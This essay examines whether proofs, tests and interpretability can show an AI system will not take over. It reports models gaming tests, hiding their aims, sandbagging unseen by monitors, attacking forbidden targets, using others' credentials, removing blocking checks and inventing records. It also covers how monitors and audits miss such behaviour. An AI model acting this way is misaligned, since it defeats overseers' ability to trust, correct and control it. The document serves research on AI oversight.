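The drone's controller was a simple formula. If a neural network chose the corrections, the verifier would have to show that, from every position between −10 and 10, the network's correction brings the drone within 5 metres of the line. In many networks, each unit either passes on a signal or outputs zero. A network with 300 such units has up to 2^300 (about 10^90) combinations of active and inactive units, and each combination gives a different formula. Verification tools rule out large groups of combinations at once to avoid checking them one at a time.

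In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used this approach to prove properties of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. Entrants in an annual verification competition have since applied their tools to an image classifier with about 138 million weights, checking modest properties such as whether a slight change to a particular picture could change its label. Frontier language models are probably thousands of times larger than that classifier.

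Defining what to prove may be a bigger obstacle than the size of the network. "The label stays the same" is an exact statement about numbers, but nobody has an equally exact statement of "this model is not scheming" that a tool could check against the weights. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current methods could not give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. Guaranteed safe AI avoids the problem by leaving the network unexplained and having the verifier approve or reject each output before it takes effect. The verifier then needs a world model good enough to predict what the output will do.

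### What "does not take over" would require

The specification would have to define takeover. The ordinary definition refers to decisive control, the will of a people and irreversibility, none of which has an agreed mathematical form. For example, a parliament might let AI systems run the tax office. It can vote to take the work back at any time, but after twenty years no official remembers how to do it. Whether the parliament has lost control is unclear, and verification would require a definition that settles the question.

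Harm in general is hard to specify for similar reasons. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and their circumstances, so the rule requires a very detailed world model. A developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but this requires a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. People also disagree about whether some outcomes are harmful.

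Developers could set a limit on something simpler to measure than harm or takeover, such as the computing power that an AI system controls. However, a measure that works well under normal conditions tends to stop working once someone optimises against it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A system could stay below the limit while persuading the people who own the computers to do what it wants. Developers could also try to learn the specification from human choices, but even unlimited data usually fits many different sets of preferences. A more cautious developer could require that the system have no incentive to influence the outside world. That might well be safe, but it would exclude much of what people want AI to do.

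Dalrymple and colleagues answer that nearly every approach to AI safety has this problem, because developers always have to decide what to train a system for. That is true, but a developer who relies on oversight can notice a poor specification and correct it along the way, whereas nothing in a proof would reveal that its specification was wrong.

The world model would have to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest that the model instead allow a range of possible responses, and that the verifier check every one. This works well for pedestrians near a self-driving car but badly for persuasion. If an AI system emails an engineer, the engineer's possible responses include sending back passwords. A verifier that allowed for this would block almost every email. If the modellers exclude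 that response, the proof depends on their guess about how well people resist persuasion by a system more capable than any they have met.

The specification must also state whose control it protects, because a proof that the system obeys its operator would not rule out the operator using it to seize power. Dalrymple and colleagues want societies to choose the acceptable risks through collective deliberation, and point out that outsiders can read and challenge a written specification. This is an advantage over a set of weights, but only if outsiders can also confirm that the running system is the one the proof describes.

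### Proofs down to the hardware

Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed in 2023 that engineers should extend proofs to the physical machine. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe the plan, engineers would begin with simple parts, such as sensors, memory and processors, and prove from physics that each one meets its specification and reveals any tampering. They would then combine these into larger systems whose proofs build on those of the parts. The plan responds to a weakness in formally verified systems, which attackers have broken into by exploiting physical properties of the underlying hardware.

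Tegmark and Omohundro would replace the neural networks in the AI itself with ordinary code wherever possible. AI tools would write the code directly, or work out what algorithm a trained network had learned and rewrite it in a form that a verifier can handle. If this worked, there would be no need to verify huge networks. But it requires that a frontier model's capabilities can be expressed as a program that people or tools can analyse. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that a capable policy may often be more complex than a model of the world it acts in, just as a program that plays chess well is more complex than the rules of chess.

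Their nearer-term examples are much more modest, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials. Engineers could build these without first defining takeover, and each would remove one thing that a hostile AI or person might use.

### Scientist AI

Bengio accepts that nobody will have a single correct model of the world. His proposed "Scientist AI" would try to explain the world rather than act in it. It would answer questions using many theories that fit the data, each weighted by its probability. It could also guard a separate AI agent. Before the agent acts, the guard would estimate the chance that the action will cause harm, and block the action if that chance is too high.

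In 2024 Bengio and colleagues proved bounds for guards of this kind. The simplest to follow is that if the true theory starts with weight p, then with probability at least 1 − δ its weight never falls below δ × p, however much data the system sees. If the true theory starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000 and the developers want 99 percent confidence, δ is 0.01 and the weight will stay at or above 1 in 100,000. The guard can therefore check every theory with at least that much weight and block the action if the risk under any of them is above the limit. With 99 percent confidence, it never lets through an action whose true risk is above the limit.

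This is weaker than the drone's proof, but engineers do not need to know which theory is right, as long as the list includes the true theory, or something very close to it, from the beginning. A guard that relies on the most pessimistic of many theories may also block nearly everything, particularly early on. The bound also assumes exact probabilities, which usually take too much computation to find. Dalrymple and colleagues say that neural networks can approximate them and should get closer with more training. But if the guarantee holds only after unlimited training, a developer cannot use it to work out how far off the guard is today. The theories must also represent harm, so the problem of specifying it remains.

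### The model and the world

The main objection to all these proposals is that a proof covers only a model of the world. Andrew Dickson developed this objection at length in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification. Mathematical proofs are about symbols, so an engineer's proof about a machine is really about a description of the machine, which may leave out whatever goes wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, as the drone's did, and the guarantee weakens accordingly. Second, an AI system that is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans would itself need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and in a world model these are at least stated explicitly, so others can check them.

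The reply about uncertainty works when engineers can measure how often the model fails, as they can for wind. They have no such record for a system more capable than any before it, so the value of ε would be a guess. The argument from the AI's own abilities also has a gap. Verifying an AI system is harder than planning as one, because a verifier has to cover every plan instead of finding one that works, and auditors cannot use an accurate model inside a neural network if they cannot read it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should build models that people can analyse formally and that come with a measured error. Progress on such models would narrow the gap, at least where someone can measure the error.

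The last reply is the most persuasive, but it is limited because a proof, unlike a real-world trial, cannot expose a problem that nobody thought to model.

How much the objection matters depends on the claim being proved. Proving that a DNA synthesiser will never make a sequence on a fixed list requires a model of the machine and its software, while proving that it will never make anything dangerous also requires a model of human biology. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. The claim that an AI system will not take over is much closer to the claim that a synthesiser will never make anything dangerous.

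### What cheap proofs change

Proofs about software have worked in practice, but they take a great deal of work. The best-known example is seL4, the small central part of an operating system. It has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and verifying them took about 20 person-years. In a US defence research programme, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even aboard a crewed helicopter. Most software is not formally verified because it would take too much work.

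AI is now making mathematical verification easier, and one British programme shows how quickly expectations have changed. ARIA, a government research funder, started Safeguarded AI in 2024, with Dalrymple as director. The programme aimed to show frontier AI working in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency cancelled a planned strand of specialised machine-learning research because Dalrymple had come to expect that general frontier models would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway.

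His successor, Ammann, set out the programme's new direction in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. It has moved £18 million into tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software. It has also shifted its focus from gatekeepers to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, because timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, worth £22 million, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. The technology for writing proofs has improved faster than the programme's founders expected, but there is still no political agreement to require them. The programme ends in 2027.

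Using AI to make proofs easier to produce is valuable for safety because nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them. A proof can be checked mechanically even if it was hard to find, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. A sound checker would reject a false proof even from a scheming model. Developers could therefore use powerful and possibly misaligned systems to verify the software that confines them.

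*Containment Verification* (2026) describes a proof about such a boundary. The proof assumes the AI might request any action, so the result does not depend on the AI's capabilities or goals. It also assumes that events in the proof's model correspond to real effects outside the computer. Of the five claims about takeover, the proof supports "it could be stopped" but does not address "it would not try".

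A proof also guarantees only what its specification states. The company that lets an agent run its computers could have a proof that no command ever removes the staff's administrator accounts, but the agent could still lock the staff out by changing all their passwords. Ammann expects that, as machines produce more of the proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. If AI systems write those too, as quickly as they now write software, people could end up approving specifications they have barely read.

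Making proofs easier to produce does not supply the facts they depend on. For the drone, somebody still has to measure how often a gust moves it more than 5 metres. For a frontier model, the corresponding fact might be how often its messages persuade an engineer to switch off a safeguard, which people can learn only by observing what the model does.

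## How much can testing an AI system show?

A developer can run a test many times and count how often a model's messages persuade an engineer to switch off a safeguard. If the model succeeds in 20 of 1,000 trials, the true rate is probably close to 2 percent. When success would be catastrophic, the developer needs a count of zero, but even then the true rate may be higher than the count suggests.

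### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails any one test with probability p, and the tests are independent. It then passes n tests in a row with probability

(1 − p)^n.

If p were large, a long clean record would be very unlikely. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5 percent, so they set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for p. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

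p ≈ 3/n.

After n independent tests without a failure, people can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After ten thousand such tests, the system could still fail about 300 times in a million uses. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a failure.

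Developers publish results from far fewer tests than that. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the new model's abilities and safety, describes 54,218 simulated tasks in which the company's monitor found no action by the model that formed part of a broader misaligned plan. Even if the monitor missed none, the true rate could still be as high as one in 18,000 tasks, by the rule of three. At that rate, Astra would take about 55 such actions a day if customers gave it a million such tasks daily.

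Independence is also hard to get. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, put Astra through six simulated environments. Ten thousand runs in one environment are good evidence about that environment and much weaker evidence about any other. If a model behaved perfectly in six environments picked at random from everything it might meet, the 95 percent bound on the share of environments where it would misbehave is 39 percent. (With so few trials the shortcut 3/n is inaccurate, and this figure comes from the full formula.)

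### Why engineers cannot rely on testing alone

Engineers faced the same problem when they used software to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a computer runs for about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before it fails. Testing 10,000 of them at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce a single failure.

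Testing would still take too long even if faults were fixed as they were found. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on six programs whose faults researchers had removed one at a time. They estimated that finding just the last fault that kept each program from reaching the required reliability would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why testing and repair improve software more and more slowly. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In their data from a military-style command system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and engineers can rule this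 out only by running the software for a long time again. The same applies when a developer retrains an AI model after it fails a test. Strictly speaking, the result is a new model, so the tests that the old model passed don't count for it.

The rule of thumb about even odds, which Bloomfield and Rushby apply to AI, follows from a formula in the same paper. Littlewood and Strigini use the formula to show how much confidence must come from sources other than testing. Suppose engineers want even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. They essentially have to believe the million-hour figure before testing begins. Aircraft engineers can base that belief on their understanding of the design, but nobody understands a frontier model that well.

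AI developers have one advantage, because copies of a model are cheap compared with aircraft. A million copies running at once would accumulate ten billion hours in about 14 months. Three billion short tests would be expensive but perhaps not absurd for a company that spends billions on computing. But Littlewood and Strigini also require the test cases to be statistically representative of real use, and running more copies cannot ensure that.

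### The King Lear problem

No test can include a real opportunity to take over the world. Developers observe AI systems while they can still modify them or shut them down, and have to predict what the systems will do once developers can no longer do either. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calls this the King Lear problem in Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. Shakespeare's king gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him, and discovers their contempt when he no longer has power.

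Suppose a model will handle ten billion tasks and could seize control in exactly one of them. A developer tests it on three billion of the other tasks and finds no misconduct. The rule of three gives an upper bound of one in a billion on the rate of misconduct in tasks like those tested, but it gives no bound for the task where the model could seize control. The test results would be the same whether the model was certain to attempt a takeover in that task or certain not to.

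Karnofsky compares the difficulty of testing AI systems with the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, when American regulators found that the company had programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. He guesses that regulators caught the company because they could test cars on real roads and examine the device responsible. Testing an AI system by giving it a real chance to disempower humanity would be too dangerous, and a neural network is much harder to examine than an engine controller.

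Developers simulate opportunities to take over, but a simulation is informative only if the model believes it is real, and a model capable of taking over a society would probably be good at recognizing a simulation. Retraining a model in response to bad test results creates a related problem, which Karnofsky names after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who hid his doping so well that he seemed unusually clean. If testers detect less deception after retraining, the model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving them or at judging when they would catch it.

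Tests can mislead even when a model is not hiding its intentions. MIRI's *Truth and Advantage*, a response to a draft of Karnofsky's essay, describes a system whose behaviour changes when it becomes smarter and works out an inconvenient truth that its developers had tried to keep from it. Its earlier good conduct was sincere, so tests at that stage would have been accurate, but they would not have shown how the system would behave later.

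### Do models know when someone is testing them?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Researchers mostly measure it by counting the runs in which the model mentions a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. Anthropic also looks for signs of it inside the network. In 2025, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported awareness of alignment testing in 14 percent of samples. Apollo's later figures in the Astra card are much higher, as are the rates for Anthropic's models in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

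| Model | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Apollo's samples in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's samples in which the model wrote that it was in a test | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, at the same reasoning effort as GPT-5.5 | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, at maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's audits in which internal signs of test awareness shaped a choice | 32% |
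| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% |

The OpenAI and Anthropic figures come from different methods, so they are not directly comparable. Counts of written remarks also miss awareness that a model does not write down, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 does not always verbalise its awareness. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models have followed the same trend, going from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly American levels within a few months.

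A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines the test only if it changes the model's behavior, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Apollo at first found that GPT-5 deceived less often in samples where it mentioned a test, but the link disappeared when researchers compared samples within a single environment. The link seems to have arisen because some environments made GPT-5 both more likely to mention a test and less likely to deceive.

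Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested give better evidence of whether that awareness affects its behaviour. Anthropic suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests in Claude Opus 4.6 and found that certain kinds of misbehaviour rose modestly, particularly cooperation with misuse (quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*). Anthropic offers another explanation for the rise, that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse.

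A small experiment on Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, found a larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting way to cheat, then added one sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34 percent to 7 percent. With the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence reduced cheating only from 57 to 53 percent. The Fable 5.2 result is what evaluators have feared, because the model behaved better when told it was being tested. However, the work took a couple of days and used one environment for this comparison, and peralice warns that it is tentative.

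Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real use. All six respected them less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, though the test cases only approximately matched the real ones. The models mentioned a test in 57 to 84 percent of test runs. When they correctly guessed what it measured, they respected the warnings 61.3 percent of the time, compared with 22.8 percent when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material.

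Results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In simulated security challenges, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be a simulation, sometimes for good reasons. The institute says the results are much weaker evidence about real situations if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real. But in earlier real incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they overstepped their limits.

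Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it is. A careless model may take risks in a test because the stakes look fake, while a scheming model has a reason to behave well. Hsu and Arnesen's result is mildly reassuring about careless models but provides little evidence about scheming ones. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment, partly because it had only three days for testing. Ivanov points out in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* that Apollo had reached a similar view of an earlier Anthropic model.

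### When "it could not do it" is still a usable claim

The tests so far have been about inclination, meaning what a model does when it has a choice. OpenAI ran a typical one after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It gave models extremely hard security problems and planted an easier target that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that the result does not show Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

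To test ability, developers instead find out what the model can do when it tries as hard as possible, so they give it good tools and remove its safeguards. A single success proves that the model has the ability, and repeated failure is evidence that it doesn't, provided that the testers got its best effort. This avoids much of the King Lear problem, since a system that cannot break into a guarded network in a test will not manage it just because the opportunity is real.

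A claim that a system is unable to take over is also easier to support because a takeover would need several abilities. The system might have to break into protected computers, persuade people, obtain money and hardware, and keep a plan going for weeks while others tried to stop it. If it lacked one of these abilities, it could not take over unless it got help with that part. For example, a small model that loses track of a task after ten minutes could not keep such a plan going. The claim is still usable when the model falls far short, the testers have tried hard to bring out its best performance, and its tools and access will not change without new tests.

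Rising capability has weakened the argument that AI systems lack dangerous abilities. OpenAI classifies Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives two ways to reach that level. One is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Breaking into computers is far from taking over a society, but developers could once have said their models lacked that ability.

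Another weakness is that a capable model might fail tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model could do so without its monitors noticing. Transformer quotes the company as saying that if Astra sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". If a model can fake failure, testers have to assume it was trying when they conclude that it could not take over, so their conclusion depends on the model's aims.

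Tests can still provide good support for narrower claims about what a model cannot do. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.2 could help teams of experts with difficult biological projects, and no report from those teams has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees that the model is below Anthropic's higher biology threshold, but complains that the company has not said what result would have crossed it. He rejects Anthropic's judgement that the model is also below a threshold for autonomous AI research, because METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9. That estimate, however, concerned another internal model of similar ability. Deciding whether a model near a threshold has crossed it depends on judgement as much as on measurement.

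### How much realistic tests and real use add

The obvious response to these difficulties is to make tests more varied and more like real work. OpenAI tried to do this with its 54,218 tasks. It took old coding tasks from its employees, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had Astra produce a new final turn. A second AI system simulated the responses of the tools Astra used, and a monitor graded the result for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

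Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 or above, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. To check realism, OpenAI asked another model to pick out the genuine run from each pair. It wrongly chose the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the two were indistinguishable. Astra mentioned being in a test in 9.6 percent of runs, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer flags. These results are good evidence that Astra oversteps less often than its predecessor in everyday coding, but weaker evidence of how often it does so. OpenAI also warns that its customers use the models differently from its employees.

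Real use has no artificial details for a model to notice, and it covers situations that testers would not think of. OpenAI also pays for adversarial audits, in which AI agents with a lot of computing power search for bad behaviour. According to Infobae, these audits have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) adds that the audits do not show how often such behaviour occurs in practice. It also reports that OpenAI considers fixed tests, observation of use and audits more convincing together than any one of them alone.

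A clean record of past models counts for something as well, though not for much. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a method that has succeeded n times out of n, when nobody knew beforehand how reliable it was. The chance that it succeeds again is

(n + 1)/(n + 2).

If ten generations of AI systems have not tried to take over, Laplace's rule of succession gives an 11/12 chance that the next won't either, or about an 8 percent chance that it will. This shows how little assurance the count alone can give, though it is not a serious forecast, because people also know that the earlier systems were too weak to succeed.

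The more often a scheming model would slip up, the more clean tests should reduce the suspicion of scheming. Suppose a developer starts with a 10 percent suspicion that a model is scheming, and thinks a scheming model would give itself away in one test in 1,000. After 3,000 clean tests, the suspicion should fall to about 0.5 percent. If the model would slip up only once in a million tests, the same 3,000 clean tests should leave the suspicion at almost exactly 10 percent.

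Current models probably slip fairly often. They cheat in ways that testers can see, and some write down their reasons. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there is "pretty strong evidence" that today's systems do not game their tasks for the sake of any very long-term goal. He also said it is very difficult to learn much from test results about settings that were not tested. Testing has found a great deal of careless and overeager behaviour but no sign of a long-term plan, in models that would probably have been bad at hiding one. Finding no such plan would be weaker evidence about a model that slips less often, and nobody can measure how often a scheming model slips from tests in which no slip was seen.

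## Can inspecting a model's internals and reasoning reveal what it aims at?

A scheming model can choose how it behaves in a test, but it may have less control over the calculations behind its behaviour. Interpretability researchers study those calculations through the model's activations, the numbers its network produces as it reads and writes. They can also read its written reasoning, or chain of thought. Tests alone provide weak evidence that a model would not try to take over, and either method might add to it.

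### Probes and feature dictionaries

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long. People can't read these lists directly, because the network spreads each concept over many numbers and uses the same numbers for many concepts.

A probe is a small classifier trained on these lists. To build one for deception, researchers collect passages in which the model is deceptive and passages in which it is honest, and record the activations h for each. They then choose weights w and a constant b so that

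p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for the deceptive passages and close to 0 for the honest ones. (To get w·h, multiply each number in h by its own weight and add up the results.) On new text, p is the probe's estimate of the chance that the model is being deceptive. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple, boring and effective.

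A probe learns whatever separates its deceptive examples from its honest ones. If every deceptive passage came from a story about a liar, the probe might only detect fiction about lying. Nobody has a labelled collection of real scheming by a capable model, so developers have to use staged examples and hope that real scheming looks similar inside the network. Probes are also less useful when deception is rare. Suppose 10 actions in a million are deceptive, and a probe catches all of them but also flags 0.1 percent of honest actions. The developer gets about 1,000 false alarms along with the 10 real ones.

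With a feature dictionary, researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a long list:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each d is a fixed pattern of numbers, and each f is how strongly that pattern is present. Training makes the sum as close to h as possible while keeping almost every f at zero. Researchers then read the passages in which a pattern is strongly present and give the pattern a label, such as "criticism of government".

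The sum is only approximate, so a dictionary can miss whatever is in the remainder. A concept that rarely came up in the dictionary's training text may have no entry, and each label is a guess based on examples. One commenter on Nanda's *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) suggested that people who understood 99.9 percent of a model could run only that part and leave out any deceptive machinery. Another replied that published explanations account for more like 20 to 50 percent of the tiny parts of a model that they cover.

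### Hunting for an aim that someone planted

Researchers test such tools by giving a model a hidden aim and asking others to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the programs that score models' answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to identify the aim. The three that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

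People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can play it repeatedly. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's usual audit on models trained to sabotage the company's work. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models using 14 planted behaviours, ranging from flattery to a secret loyalty to Russia's interests.

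| Models audited | Auditor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model built by Marks and colleagues | Four human teams | Three found the aim |
| The same model (Anthropic) | One AI agent | Found it in 13% of runs |
| The same model (Anthropic) | Many AI agents with pooled findings | Found it in 42% of runs |
| Models with ten planted behaviours (Anthropic) | An AI agent, with a person reviewing its transcripts | Found 7 of 10 |
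| Three saboteurs and two benign models (Treutlein and colleagues) | A researcher with an AI agent | Identified all five correctly |
| The same five models (Treutlein and colleagues) | The AI agent alone | Found one of the three saboteurs |
| 56 models that resist confessing (Sheshadri and colleagues) | An AI agent that could only chat | Succeeded in 35.5% of runs |
| The same 56 models (Sheshadri and colleagues) | The same agent with the best extra tool | Succeeded in 58.0% of runs |

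The saboteurs were fairly easy to catch, since nobody had trained them to hide, but the agent still missed two of them. It produced about 2,100 transcripts and nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it left this evidence out when it summarised them all. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, the best tools used another AI model to write many varied prompts, without looking inside the model being tested. Feature dictionaries helped in some cases but little overall. On one set of models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 of 16 with a dictionary, and 15 of 16 with each of two prompting tools. In another case, the hidden behaviour was faking solutions to programming problems. The dictionary showed closely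 related entries, but the agent failed to make the connection.

That agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable investigator might make better use of the same evidence. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning the original game. But on the models that Sheshadri and colleagues made hardest to audit, success averaged 22.2 percent across all the tools, and no tool beat simply chatting with the model by more than 2.1 percentage points.

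### Ruling out an aim that nobody planted

A developer auditing a real model wants to know how much a clean result should reassure it. Let s be its suspicion beforehand that the model has a dangerous hidden aim, and d the chance that the audit would find one. If the audit never accuses an innocent model, the suspicion after a clean result should be

s(1 − d) / (s(1 − d) + 1 − s).

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden aim. If an audit that catches 58 percent of hidden aims finds nothing, that chance falls to about 4.5 percent. If the audit catches only 22 percent, the chance falls to 8 percent. To bring it down to 0.1 percent, the audit would have to catch about 99 percent.

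The larger problem is that nobody knows d for real models. Researchers can measure it only on aims they planted themselves, and there are reasons to think those are easier to find. Planting an aim usually takes a short burst of narrow training, which Sheshadri and colleagues warn may leave more obvious traces than an aim that develops gradually. The model also hides its aim only as well as its makers taught it to. The scoring is generous too. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent made ten guesses, and a program that had the answer counted the run as a success if any of them was right. In a real audit no one has the answer, so all ten guesses would remain unconfirmed.

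Researchers can find a planted aim from one good clue, but to rule out an unknown aim they would have to check everything the model might be doing. When a search finds no deception, Nanda asks, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" Inspection, like testing, also can't show how a model will behave once it becomes smarter.

### Reading thoughts that a model does not write down

A newer technique makes it possible to look for unexpected aims without labelled examples. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. They measured how a small change to the activations at one layer alters what the model computes at its last layer, for the current token and all later ones. Averaging this over 1,000 prompts gives a table of numbers J for each layer.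 Leaving out a rescaling step, the score of every word in the model's vocabulary is

scores = W × J × h,

where W is the model's own conversion from last-layer activations to words. The highest scores give a short list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Models also seem to use these concepts for complex reasoning. When the concepts were suppressed, a model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. In a model trained to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick". In some tests it included "fake" and "fictional", which are signs of evaluation awareness. When the researchers removed those concepts, the model showed malicious tendencies that it had not otherwise shown.

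Gurnee and colleagues describe their tool as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Most of what the model represents lies outside the part the tool reads. The researchers also knew beforehand what was wrong with the two misbehaving models they examined. Someone who didn't might be unable to tell whether "trick" was a sign of malice or of a model thinking about card games.

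They also found that they could change these unspoken concepts by training a model to voice ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better even without interruptions. This could be a useful way to improve a model, but training its thoughts to look good may make them worse evidence of its aims. The same risk is better known for the chain of thought.

### Why written reasoning is useful but fragile

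In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), including co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, made the case for reading models' reasoning. They argue that a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the chain of thought, much as a person doing long division needs paper. In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all frontier models, information passes upwards through a fixed number of layers, and it can return from a late layer to an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it back. People can usually understand the chain of thought because models learn from human writing.

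A monitor can look for misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes down. Models that cheated have written things like "Let's hack". Models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, and they often do so on easier ones too. Developers can rely more on monitoring for hard tasks, because on easier ones a model could stop writing out its reasoning once it detected that someone was reading.

Korbak and colleagues gave four ways in which developers could lose this advantage:

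- Training that rewards only correct answers could let the reasoning drift away from readable English.
- Rewarding reasoning that looks good could teach a model to write acceptable reasoning instead of its real reasons.
- Training on the final answers could have a similar effect indirectly, because the same weights produce both.
- New designs could let models reason at length without writing anything.

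They also warned that a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety. Some dangerous acts need little reasoning, particularly once people routinely trust AI systems with important work.

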